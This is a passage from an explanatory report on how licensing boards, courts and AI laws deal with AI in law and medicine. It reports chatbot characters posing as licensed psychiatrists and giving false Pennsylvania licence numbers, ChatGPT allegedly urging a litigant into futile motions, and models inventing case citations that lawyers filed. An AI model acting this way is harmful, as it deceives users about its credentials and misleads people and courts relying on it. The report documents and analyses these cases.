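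Colorado's new law does not apply either, because a brief isn't a decision about a consumer and the law doesn't cover legal services. The 2024 version did cover them, but only decisions about who could get a lawyer and on what terms, not the quality of the lawyer's work. Texas's bans don't apply because they require bad intent, and Moran was only careless.

The FTC has no obvious case against Moran, because she misled a judge rather than a consumer. It could pursue a seller that falsely promised its legal research tool would never invent cases. That might prevent more bad briefs than disciplining one lawyer, but it wouldn't work against the maker of an ordinary chatbot who warns users to check its answers. Those who can act on the brief itself are the judge, Moran's client and her licensing body.

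### Test two: the clinic's faulty triage tool

The clinic is a better test of general AI law because both the developer and the clinic's owner made decisions that contributed to the harm.

The EU's AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use of AI. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, the developer of a tool that ranks women's heart attacks too low would probably breach its duties on accuracy, training data and risk management. The clinic would have to follow the tool's instructions, have a competent person oversee it and report serious incidents. If it told staff to accept every ranking, it would breach its oversight duty. A national authority could fine either company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller firms face lower limits. A harmed patient could complain to that authority, and Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*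 also lists a right to an explanation of individual decisions.

None of this can happen before December 2027, and it could take longer if the tool counts as a medical device. Until then, European patients depend on medical-device law, malpractice claims and the doctor's regulator. A tool that sorts routine appointments isn't on the emergency list, so it would be high-risk only if it were a medical device that needed outside approval.

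Colorado's new law lists health care as a covered field but exempts most of it. Clinics that fall under the federal health privacy law, as most do, need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. The exemption extends to contractors that handle patient data for them, which could include the tool's developer, and to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. Oddly, a clinic that treats Coloradans by video from another state doesn't get the exemption, so its patients have more rights than those of a local clinic. Even that clinic would only have to disclose the tool and offer a review, since the law doesn't require the tool's ranking to be right.

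If the tool treated women worse because of their sex, a patient might be able to sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws. Under the new law, courts should divide the blame between developer and deployer according to fault. Otherwise the state medical board is the main public body that could act, and only against the doctor. Colorado also passed two bills on AI in health care in 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*, so its legislators seem to prefer to handle medicine separately.

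In Texas, health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in their treatment, and the attorney general could act against a clinic that did not. A clinic that bought a bad tool in good faith would not break the Act's bans. The attorney general or the FTC could pursue the developer if it had exaggerated the tool's accuracy, as Texas pursued Pieces, but a developer that made modest claims about a dangerous tool would be harder to pursue.

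On paper, general AI law is therefore better suited to dealing with the triage tool, while the brief is a matter for courts and licensing bodies. As of December 2026, however, neither Europe nor Colorado can yet apply its law to such a tool.

### Federal pre-emption and the boards

American licensing boards get their powers from state statutes. Congress can override state law (pre-emption), so a federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI could also restrict these boards.

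The most sweeping proposal was a ten-year moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Forty attorneys general opposed it, while Colorado's governor supported the idea, as EPIC notes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The moratorium had no exemption for professional licensing. Its main exception protected general laws that treated AI the same as other software with comparable functions, and another protected provisions that carried a criminal penalty. Boards could probably still have disciplined Moran for incompetence, since the duty of competence applies to her and not to the chatbot. A medical board's rule requiring doctors to tell patients about AI would have been at greater risk, because it singles out AI.

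An unauthorised practice case against a chatbot company is harder to predict. The exception for general laws compared AI with other software, whereas practice acts were written for people. But unlicensed practice is a crime in many states, so the criminal exception might have preserved practice acts. Boards would have had to litigate the question, probably against companies with far more money.

President Trump returned to the idea in an executive order in December 2025. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and singled out Colorado's. The order also asked for a bill to pre-empt state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety and states' own purchases of AI, but not for professional licensing. However, an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself.

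The White House's proposals to Congress in March 2026 were more favourable to boards, though they didn't exempt licensing by name either. States could have kept enforcing general laws against AI developers and users, but could not have unduly burdened the use of AI for activities that are lawful without it. Practising medicine without a licence is unlawful with or without AI, so boards could presumably still have pursued it. A doctor, though, could have argued that a duty to disclose AI use burdened a lawful activity.

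Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That should make broad pre-emption harder to pass. Companies can still challenge state AI laws in court, as xAI has, and a ruling against a state's AI statute could give them arguments against a licensing board's AI rules.

The federal government has offered little to replace the state laws it opposes. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Google, voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The commitments do not cover the clinics, law firms and employers that use the companies' models.

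## The case for extending licensing to AI services

Suppose that after Ms Moran's brief ends her client's claim, he asks a free chatbot whether he can still sue the factory. If a neighbour without a law licence read his papers, told him he could and drafted the court documents, the neighbour would probably be committing unauthorised practice of law. Supporters of extending licensing think the chatbot's maker should be treated like the neighbour. They argue that if a service does work the law reserves for a licensed profession, the service or its maker should hold a licence or stop.

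The other two approaches work badly in this case because the company that makes the chatbot has no licence to lose, and general AI law in the United States could punish the company mostly for false advertising or missing disclosures.

There are three quite different ways to extend licensing:

- *Enforce practice acts against AI services.* Boards, attorneys general or injured people would take AI companies to court for unauthorised practice, as boards already do with unlicensed people. The company would have to stop, or put a licence holder in charge of the work.
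- *License the AI system.* A regulator would test a system before it did professional work, and withdraw permission if it performed badly. Haupt wants this for AI that advises people without supervision.
- *License the people behind the system.* Those who build or audit AI would form a regulated profession, and a board could remove them from it.

### A chatbot with a false medical licence

Pennsylvania is testing whether a practice act covers a chatbot in a case against Character Technologies, whose service, Character.AI, lets people talk to AI characters that other users have designed. In 2026 an investigator from the Pennsylvania Department of State opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot brought up depression and asked if he wanted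 to book an assessment. When he asked if it could judge whether medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave him a false licence number.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which the department and the State Board of Medicine filed on 1 May, reports that users had interacted with the chatbot Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April. The petition relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or offer to, without a licence. The board can ask a court to stop a violation without showing that it injured anyone. This makes enforcement easier, because it would be hard to trace a patient's injury to one chat among 45,500.

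The investigator also didn't need to see inside the model or wait for a patient to complain. According to White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, a state task force had been looking since February for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration has also invited the public to report such chatbots.

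Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. As the law firm Dechert explains the argument, a user who knows a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. This would be a good defence against a patient who sued for damages, but it is less obviously a defence against the medical board, because the Act also covers an unlicensed offer to practise, whether or not anyone relies on it.

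A commentator interviewed by TechTarget expects the company to also cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A user wrote Emilie's profile, but the company's model produced the licence number, so this defence looks weaker for the number. The same commentator thinks that if Pennsylvania wins, other states could use their own practice acts, some decades old, without passing any AI law.

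Licensing boards would have many companies to pursue. White, a reporter for Spotlight PA, tried characters on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI), and characters on all five gave him a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when he prompted them for one. On some sites he had to write the doctor's description himself, which makes those companies look less culpable than if they had supplied a psychiatrist character. Even so, a board that sues one company at a time will struggle to keep up.

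### The sale of Character.AI

The Pennsylvania court may never decide the question. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, though generally not a government's action to enforce its safety laws. No ruling on Pennsylvania's petition has become public.

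The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia then tried to use the bankruptcy to get what Pennsylvania had sued for. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the notice they filed two days later, which listed conditions for any buyer, including removing characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. Several states had been investigating the company and had failed to agree on terms with it before the bankruptcy. Only Kentucky's attorney general had sued.

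The states have made little progress. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the judge indicated on 30 October that the court would overrule objections to the sale rules. The standard contract the company then offered to bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions, so any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale.

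On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder, with an offer of over $32 million for the platform, the brand and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) adds that the buyer has promised to maintain the service's safety standards and won't receive the accounts of users under 18. The announcement doesn't mention characters that pose as doctors. The bankruptcy court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. A medical board brought the case about Emilie, but for now a bankruptcy judge has more say over who will run the character and on what terms. Pennsylvania could presumably sue the new owner if the character kept claiming to have a licence.

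### The insurer's case against OpenAI

The best-known case about legal advice does not involve a licensing body. According to Pierga's *GPT, Esquire* (2026), Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026. The dispute began after Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her the release she had signed ruled this out.

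Nippon alleges that she then turned to ChatGPT, which encouraged her to challenge the settlement and helped her draft a motion to do so. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she then allegedly filed 21 motions, a subpoena, eight notices and statements and, when the court turned her down, a new lawsuit, all with ChatGPT's help. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of unlicensed practice of law and of interfering with the settlement contract. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

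OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The case was still pending in October.

The outcome may depend on which statute Nippon's lawyers chose. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) explains that Illinois has two laws on unauthorised practice. The Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practising law, and the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish thinks the 1917 Act is the obvious fit, but Nippon relied on the older one. OpenAI's defence would probably carry less weight under the 1917 Act, since a corporation that breaks it is by definition not a lawyer. If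 Nippon loses, the ruling may show only that it relied on the wrong law.

Nippon is also an odd party to enforce a practice act. These laws exist mainly to protect clients from incompetent help, but Nippon is suing as the opponent of Dela Torre, the person who used ChatGPT. If she had won her motion, Nippon would have had even more reason to object. A private lawsuit doesn't draw on a board's budget, but the plaintiff sues to recover its own losses, which may have little to do with harm to the public.

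CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit that is closer to the purpose of licensing laws. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke California law when ChatGPT advised a man on treatment for his mental health problems. Here too, a court will decide whether the software practised a profession, and the state's licensing boards did not bring the case.

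### Bans written for chatbots

Some legislatures have acted without waiting for courts to interpret practice acts. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws remove the need to argue about whether software can "practise" therapy. They also exclude AI from the work however well it performs, whereas a licence would not.

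A broader bill in New York would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The state Senate passed an amended version on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. Dechert points out that under this version a company could not escape liability by telling users they were talking to a chatbot. That would remove much of the defence Character Technologies relies on in Pennsylvania. Penalties could reach $15,000 a day.

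The amendments also removed a provision that let users sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general. Licensing boards keep the registers, so they would be best able to recognise a false claim to a licence, but they would have to persuade the attorney general's office to bring the case.

### Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions

The second version, a licence for the system itself, has made less progress. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in Congress, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised it and the state allowed it. Workman (2026), in *Automating Licensed Professions*, notes that one such system could do the work of many human prescribers. She also points out that the bill doesn't cover what would happen if the AI made a mistake. Licensed doctors can face malpractice claims and discipline, but the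 bill would let AI prescribe without being subject to either.

Utah has come closest to licensing an AI service. In January 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy authorised the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions using its AI system. Their "mitigation agreement" relaxes some of the usual rules while the company tries out its product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In the first phase, a physician reviews the renewals.

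Critics are mainly worried about what happens after that phase. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, and ten other organisations said that several such pilots start with doctors checking an initial set of cases and then move towards AI that acts alone. This design is good at catching common errors, but a rare one, such as a dangerous interaction between two drugs that few patients take together, is more likely to turn up after doctors have stopped checking every renewal.

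On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board's chair, Alan Smith, wrote to the AI office asking it to suspend the pilot. The board discussed the letter on 21 May (Utah Medical Board, 2026). Some members objected mainly to the process. Craig Davis and Jonathan Olsen, both doctors, were unhappy with how the office had launched the pilot and wanted it to consult the board when reviewing and testing such projects. William Hamilton, another doctor, welcomed AI in medicine but not the way the state had introduced it. Smith said that an AI system depends on the information it receives, and that patients leave things out of their medical history, sometimes on purpose.

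All nine board members present voted to ratify the letter, but two of them, Rachel MacKay and Grant Madsen, explained why they had not originally signed it. They were the only members at the meeting who represented the public. The minutes don't include their reasons, but critics who think that boards protect their own profession's work will notice that neither public representative had signed.

Zach Boyd of the AI office told the board about changes the office had made to its pilots since the complaint. The board voted to hold a separate meeting with the office on how to regulate AI safely. But the state declined to suspend the pilot, according to slides a lawyer from the Federation of State Medical Boards showed regulators in August. Doctronic's system does work the state normally reserves for people the board oversees, yet the board's letter of objection had no special legal force.

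### Who should decide about AI doctors

The 11 organisations tried to turn Utah's dispute into a national one. In a letter dated 30 July 2026, they urged the Federation of State Medical Boards to get its member boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until the legality and safety of the renewals had been reviewed. The signatories included Public Citizen, the National Health Law Program, Physicians for a National Health Program, the National Association of Social Workers and AFT, a union with members in health care.

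The letter mainly argues that renewing a prescription takes judgement. The patient's condition may have changed, a blood test may be overdue, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the first. The letter also warns that doctors who supervise AI may end up approving its output without much thought, especially where managers want speed. It calls the evidence for such systems thin, since companies have relied on simulations, their own unpublished papers and comparisons made in other settings.

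The organisations asked boards to adopt five principles:

1. A licensed clinician who has looked at the patient's circumstances must be accountable for every prescription, diagnosis and treatment recommendation.
2. Clinicians must document when they override or reject the AI's output, so that a board can tell whether the supervision was real.
3. Patients must learn that AI was involved and how far a doctor reviewed its work.
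4. Companies and clinics must keep records of what the system relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded.
5. Boards should work with federal regulators where an AI system may be a medical device.

The fourth principle would help most with enforcement. Without the record it requires, a board investigating a complaint about a bad renewal couldn't tell whether the software, the supervising doctor or the patient's incomplete answers had caused it. The first principle would in effect ban the later phases of a pilot like Doctronic's.

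The letter also argues that state offices with expertise in technology should defer to licensing boards on medical questions. Utah's example makes that argument partly persuasive, because the board knew things about patients that an AI office might not, such as how often they forget to mention a medicine. But boards have a stake in whether these offices defer to them, and an office that needed the medical board's consent for every trial might never approve one.

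The Federation cannot settle the matter, because it only advises its member boards and does not license or discipline anyone. It convened a working group on AI in 2026, and the August slides list a report to its House of Delegates in April 2027. By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas and Texas had followed Utah in enacting sandboxes for AI in health care, seven more states had bills pending, and a national coalition was preparing further bills for 2027.

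Washington state may go the other way. Its medical commission is drafting a policy affirming that only humans can hold a licence, which would rule out licensing an AI system as if it were a doctor. But the policy alone wouldn't settle how much work an unlicensed system may do under a doctor's supervision, or stop the legislature from creating a sandbox.

The FDA could end up with more influence than either kind of state body. It cleared its first AI agent, UpDoc, in December 2025, according to the Federation lawyer's slides. UpDoc adjusts insulin doses and orders laboratory tests between appointments, within limits that a clinician sets. FDA clearance is the nearest thing in American medicine to a licence for software, because a regulator examines the product first and approves it for a defined use. Some legal scholars think autonomous prescribing systems like Doctronic's also count as medical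 devices. If they are right, a state sandbox alone would not be enough for such a system to operate lawfully.

### Licensing the people who build AI

The third version would give AI developers the personal accountability that Mittelstadt found missing in 2019. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) proposed a remedy modelled on its own profession to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency then preparing a framework for managing AI risks. Developers should involve a licensed engineer or another certified person, the NSPE said, who would be responsible for protecting the public and have the authority to approve or reject a project's methods. The framework is voluntary, so it could not have made this compulsory.

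In *Statutory Professions in AI Governance and Their Consequences for Explainable AI* (2023), Labhaoise NiFhaolain, Andrew Hines and Vivek Nallur proposed a new profession, the "AI architect", created by statute as medicine and law are. An architect would be responsible for keeping the risk of harm low, answer for any harm that occurred and explain the model to the people it affected. Architects would need to understand the model to do this, so the researchers expected them to push companies towards more transparent systems.

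A licensed AI architect would have helped with the clinic's triage tool, which ranked women with heart attacks too low. One person would have had to sign off on the training data, and a board could later have asked why they accepted data that came mostly from men. A company would also find it harder to ignore an architect who could lose their career by giving in to pressure.

Requiring a licensed architect to certify an AI system works less well for a general chatbot. An engineer who seals a bridge design can check the calculations for that bridge, but nobody can check in advance every answer that ChatGPT will give. The architect could certify only that the company had tested the model properly, and licensing boards would need an agreed testing standard before they could discipline anyone. Boards would also need members who understood such models, and most people with that knowledge would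 probably work for the companies concerned.

*Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, from CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, summarises an opinion piece that avoids these problems by making organisations responsible. Companies that develop or deploy AI for professional purposes would have to test its accuracy, disclose its limits, keep records, provide human oversight, identify conflicts of interest and accept liability for foreseeable harm. The proposal would apply professional duties to these companies without creating a new profession. It looks much like general AI law with stricter rules for professional work, and it would need an enforcer with power over companies.

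### Cost and access

The most serious objection is that licensing would take help away from people who can't get it elsewhere. Moran's client may not be able to pay a second lawyer, so his alternative to a chatbot is probably no advice at all. Many people are evidently in his position. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of court filings by self-represented litigants, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT's release.

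Strom (2026) reports in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that, among people without lawyers, employment lawsuits rose 49% in 2025 and federal housing discrimination suits rose 69% in the first nine months of that year. The figures come from law firms that defend companies, and neither measures how many litigants used AI. Still, AI tools can summarise long arguments, explain court rules and format documents, all of which used to cost money.

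Supporters of licensing reply that bad help can be worse than none. According to Nippon, Dela Torre had correct advice from a lawyer but ended up in a long fight she couldn't win. Bad help can also raise costs for opposing parties. A lawyer who defends employers told Strom that cases against litigants who use AI can cost 10% to 15% more, because those litigants demand larger settlements and file more motions. Some self-represented litigants have won with AI's help, but nobody tracks how many, so neither side of the licensing debate can show whether the tools do more good than harm.

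The same disagreement runs through the argument about Doctronic. Public Citizen and its co-signatories accept that shortages of medical professionals are serious but don't think they justify weaker safeguards. They compare the AI system with an attentive doctor who notices an overdue blood test. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment for two months would compare it with going without medication. A trial that followed both patients who can see a doctor promptly and patients who can't could settle much of this. Simulations can't, because they don't follow real patients who may miss doses.

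Complying with licensing rules also costs money. OpenAI could afford to have a system tested in 50 states, but a legal aid charity with a small chatbot for tenants might not. Supporters can reply that the cost depends on what the rules require. A rule against posing as a doctor costs an honest service almost nothing, while a separate licence in every state could cost a great deal. States could also make help from human professionals cheaper. Tennessee's Supreme Court, for example, has asked for public comments on reforming the regulation of legal services, though its request didn't mention AI.

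### Free speech

AI companies also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, which the First Amendment protects. The fullest test so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a final answer on whether the output was protected speech.

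*Chiles v. Salazar* has since given the companies a better argument. If talk therapy by a licensed counsellor is speech, a company can argue that the same words from a chatbot are also speech, and that its users have a right to read them. The bans on AI therapy may survive this argument because, unlike Colorado's law on conversion therapy, they apply regardless of the viewpoint in the chatbot's output. But no court has had to decide whether a state can ban a chatbot from producing words that a licensed person could lawfully say.

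Rules against false claims are easier to defend against free-speech objections. The claim that Emilie held Pennsylvania licence PS306189 was factually false, and a state that punishes people for lying about a medical licence is not suppressing an opinion about medicine. This helps Pennsylvania's petition, which centres on a character that claimed to be a licensed doctor. Nippon's suit is more vulnerable because it challenges the content of legal arguments and drafting.

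### Information or advice

A practice act has to separate professional advice, which needs a licence, from general information, which anyone may give. Chatbots make this harder because the same model can give both within a minute. If Moran's client asks a chatbot how long people have to sue over a workplace injury, the answer is general information that he could find in a library. If he then types in the date of his accident and asks whether he is too late, the answer he needs is legal advice by most definitions.

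The opinion piece that CLEAR summarises argues that this distinction becomes harder to maintain as AI systems evaluate people's circumstances and recommend what to do. Opponents of licensing conclude that a strict rule would force companies to make chatbots useless for legal and medical questions, while a loose one would cover nothing. Companies couldn't easily comply by refusing certain topics, because almost any question about a landlord, a rash or a tax bill can turn into a request for advice.

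One reply is to regulate what the service claims to be, as Pennsylvania and New York are trying to do. It is easy to prove that a licence number is false, and nobody needs to decide where information ends and professional advice begins. This would do nothing about a chatbot that gives terrible advice while truthfully describing itself as software.

Another approach is to regulate acts that have legal effect. The lawyer from the Federation of State Medical Boards distinguishes tools that make suggestions for a person to accept or reject from tools that act without a person reviewing each step. A tool that renews prescriptions belongs in the second group, because the pharmacy will dispense the tablets. So would a tool that files court documents or seals drawings. Regulators could require a licence or a licensed supervisor for those acts without restricting ordinary conversation. Moran's client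 could still get an answer about the deadline, right or wrong, and would have to decide for himself whether to trust it.

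## Do lawyer regulators act on AI misuse?

Law has a longer record of AI misuse than any other licensed profession. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* $5,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Five months later Colorado suspended a lawyer who had done much the same. Courts have since flagged hundreds more lawyers. That is enough to test Seana Willing and Lucian Pera's claim that the existing ethics rules can handle AI.

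### What Opinion 512 requires

The American Bar Association issued its main guidance, Formal Opinion 512, on 29 July 2024. It deals with generative AI, meaning tools that write text or produce other content on request. Nobody can lose a licence for breaking the opinion itself, but a disciplinary body can use it to interpret its own state's rules. It covers six existing duties:

- *Competence.* Lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, though they needn't become experts in it, and must check its output to an "appropriate degree".
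- *Confidentiality.* Before entering a client's information, a lawyer must consider who else might see it. If the tool learns from what its users type, the client has to give informed consent, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter doesn't count.
- *Communication.* Lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI if the clients ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case.
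- *Candour.* Before filing anything, lawyers must check the citations and the legal analysis. They must also correct false statements they have already made to the court.
- *Supervision.* Managers need clear policies on AI and must train their staff to follow them.
- *Fees.* Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, including time spent checking the output. They generally can't charge a client for learning to use a tool.

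LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes the opinion's acceptance of AI in legal work but argues that its guidance on fees is wrong.

A bigger gap concerns how much checking a lawyer must do, which under the opinion "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that this leaves each firm to design its own process. In the Association's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large batch of contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller sample and found its summaries accurate. The Association also accepted that tools built for lawyers may need less checking.

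The allowance for lawyers' tools now looks too generous. Varun Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that leading legal research products hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real sources before answering, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In April 2026 a lawyer in a federal appeal admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product sold with the legal database Westlaw. The court warned that errors remain a risk even when the tool comes from a trusted supplier.

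The vagueness of Opinion 512 hardly matters for court papers, because judges have adopted a stricter standard. *When AI gets lawyers in trouble* (Ham, 2026) reports that the California Court of Appeal published its 2025 decision in *Noland v. Land of the Free* as a warning that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer hasn't personally read and verified. No court has set such a rule for contracts or letters of advice, so a lawyer who let a faulty clause through could argue that testing the tool on a sample was enough.

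### New wording in 2026

Rhode Island's Supreme Court amended its professional conduct rules in June 2026, as ABA Journal reported. The amended rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated work and extend their duty of confidentiality to data they share with AI systems. Ohio's Board of Professional Conduct instead published a nonbinding ethics guide for lawyers and judges.

Florida changed its court rules rather than its rules for lawyers. Since 15 June, its judges have had express authority to sanction anyone who files fabricated or inaccurate citations, including self-represented litigants, whom no licensing body could discipline. Filers must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library.

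California's proposals go further than telling lawyers to verify every citation. One would define "revealing" a client's confidence to include exposing it to an AI tool. Another would add a comment on client communication that may require lawyers to work out how outside systems process their clients' information. The State Bar's ethics committee drafted the proposals after the state Supreme Court directed it to consider more guidance on AI, including "agentic" tools, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The comment period closed on 6 August.

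The confidentiality proposal has attracted the most criticism. Jonah Perlin of Georgetown fears that it could discourage lawyers from using AI by implying that most tools create a material risk. James Ham, who represents California lawyers in disciplinary cases, thinks the usual warnings about uploading client data are largely overblown. He says most models train on users' data only with their agreement, though some consumer services train on conversations unless the user opts out. A lawyer who has pasted a client's file into one of those services would have trouble knowing where the confidentiality duty begins, so some clarification seems useful.

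Regulators haven't needed to change their rules to bring cases over fabricated citations. The Nebraska Supreme Court held in March 2026 that existing rules could deal with fictitious authority "whether through generative AI or not".

### Lawyers who lost the right to practise

Four cases show how suspensions have come about. The last column counts from the filing of the faulty document to the penalty.

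| Lawyer | Conduct | Penalty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zachariah Crabill, Colorado | Filed ChatGPT's cases without reading them, then blamed an intern | One year and one day, with 90 days served (November 2023) | About 6 months |
| W. Gregory Lake, Nebraska | Filed a brief with 20 faulty authorities and denied using AI | Temporary suspension (April 2026) | About 8 months |
| Jisuh Lee, Ontario | Cited three nonexistent cases and lied about who had used ChatGPT | Six months (July 2026) | Just over a year |
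| Arleesha Wilson, Ohio | Cited four nonexistent cases, was evasive in court and neglected other clients | Indefinite suspension (November 2026) | About a year and a half |

Crabill discovered before a hearing that the cases ChatGPT gave him were unreliable, but he didn't tell the judge. When the judge raised the problem, Crabill falsely blamed a legal intern, and he admitted using ChatGPT only in a later affidavit. He would serve the rest of his suspension only if he violated his two-year probation.

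Lake filed a brief for the husband in a divorce appeal on 31 July 2025, and the wife's lawyers asked the court to strike it on 26 August. According to Vaquill's *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026), Lake said that he had pasted citations from Westlaw without checking them, and that his computer screen had cracked while he was travelling. He told the justices in February that he hadn't used AI. In March they struck the brief, dismissed his client's appeal and referred him to the state's Counsel for Discipline. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) describes their opinion as harsh and unanimous.

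About four weeks later the chief justice suspended Lake until further notice. Two days before the news broke, Lake had admitted in an affidavit that he had used AI. Nebraska could move this fast partly because the court that caught him also controls his licence. The court didn't have to decide whether AI had written the brief, and it never did. It agreed with other courts that a lawyer who avoids checking can count as "knowingly" misleading a court. That interpretation would make it harder for Ms Moran, the lawyer with three invented cases, to plead that she hadn't known they were invented.

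Ontario judge Frederick Myers couldn't find several cases that a lawyer named Lee had cited in a family case in spring 2025. According to Law Society Gazette's *Canadian lawyer 'misled court on AI use'* (2026), Lee first denied using ChatGPT, then told the judge that her staff had used it, and then that a law student had. When the Law Society of Ontario investigated, she finally admitted that she had prepared the document herself and employed no associate or student at the time.

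The Law Society Tribunal, which hears Ontario's disciplinary cases, treated unchecked use of AI as misconduct but was far more troubled by the lies, according to Law Times' *‘Out of character’*. The tribunal accepted the six-month penalty that Lee and the Law Society had jointly proposed, partly because she had a clean 30-year record and had kept working for the client without pay after legal aid withdrew its funding. Neither side could find an earlier Ontario penalty to compare it with. In June, the tribunal had ordered another lawyer, Shahryar Mazaheri, to pay the Law Society $31,150 for using AI-hallucinated material to challenge the suspension of his own licence.

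Wilson's case is weaker evidence of what regulators do about AI, because it involved so many other ethics violations. She was suing the city of Cleveland, and about two weeks after she filed her brief in 2025, the city told the court that four cases cited in the brief didn't exist. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when the judge asked for copies, Wilson sent 1,395 pages of case law, none of it from the four cases. At a contempt hearing she offered three other cases, then confirmed that she had used AI. The judge fined her $7,500 in October 2025.

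Ohio's Supreme Court might have suspended the lawyer indefinitely even if she had never used a chatbot. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters. In one, a dispute over a roof, her clients later won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had paid none of the court-ordered penalties.

All four lawyers had made matters worse by hiding what happened, so these cases don't show that a regulator will suspend someone who is careless but honest. Better evidence comes from Minnesota, where disciplinary counsel filed a petition in August 2026 against Faisal Ahmed, who had cited two nonexistent cases. He agreed to a reprimand and a 30-day suspension, but in October the state Supreme Court still had to approve the discipline.

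California's regulator has been the most active. In February 2026 the State Bar Court approved an agreement under which a Los Angeles lawyer accepted discipline for invented quotations in appellate briefs. *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors* (Konnath, 2026) reports that he had "recklessly and with gross negligence" failed to work competently. Ham sees signs that the State Bar regards such cases as possible moral turpitude, a category for serious dishonesty that can also include gross negligence.

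In April the State Bar announced charges against two more lawyers and an agreed 30-day suspension for a third, Sepideh Ardestani. Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* (2026) reports that Omid Khalifeh faces six counts for allegedly citing a nonexistent case in a federal trademark dispute and falsely certifying that he had verified it. Steven Romeyn allegedly filed a personal injury pleading with many invented authorities, and is charged with failing to act diligently and misrepresenting the pleading's accuracy. Either lawyer could still contest the charges before the State Bar Court.

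In Australia, a regulator restricted a solicitor's practice instead of suspending him. The solicitor had given a family court in Victoria a list of cases that didn't exist in July 2024. In August 2025 the Victorian Legal Services Board changed the terms of his practising certificate, so that he could no longer run his own firm or handle clients' money and had to work under supervision for two years. In England, the High Court referred lawyers in two cases to their regulators in June 2025.

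### How one suspension led to another

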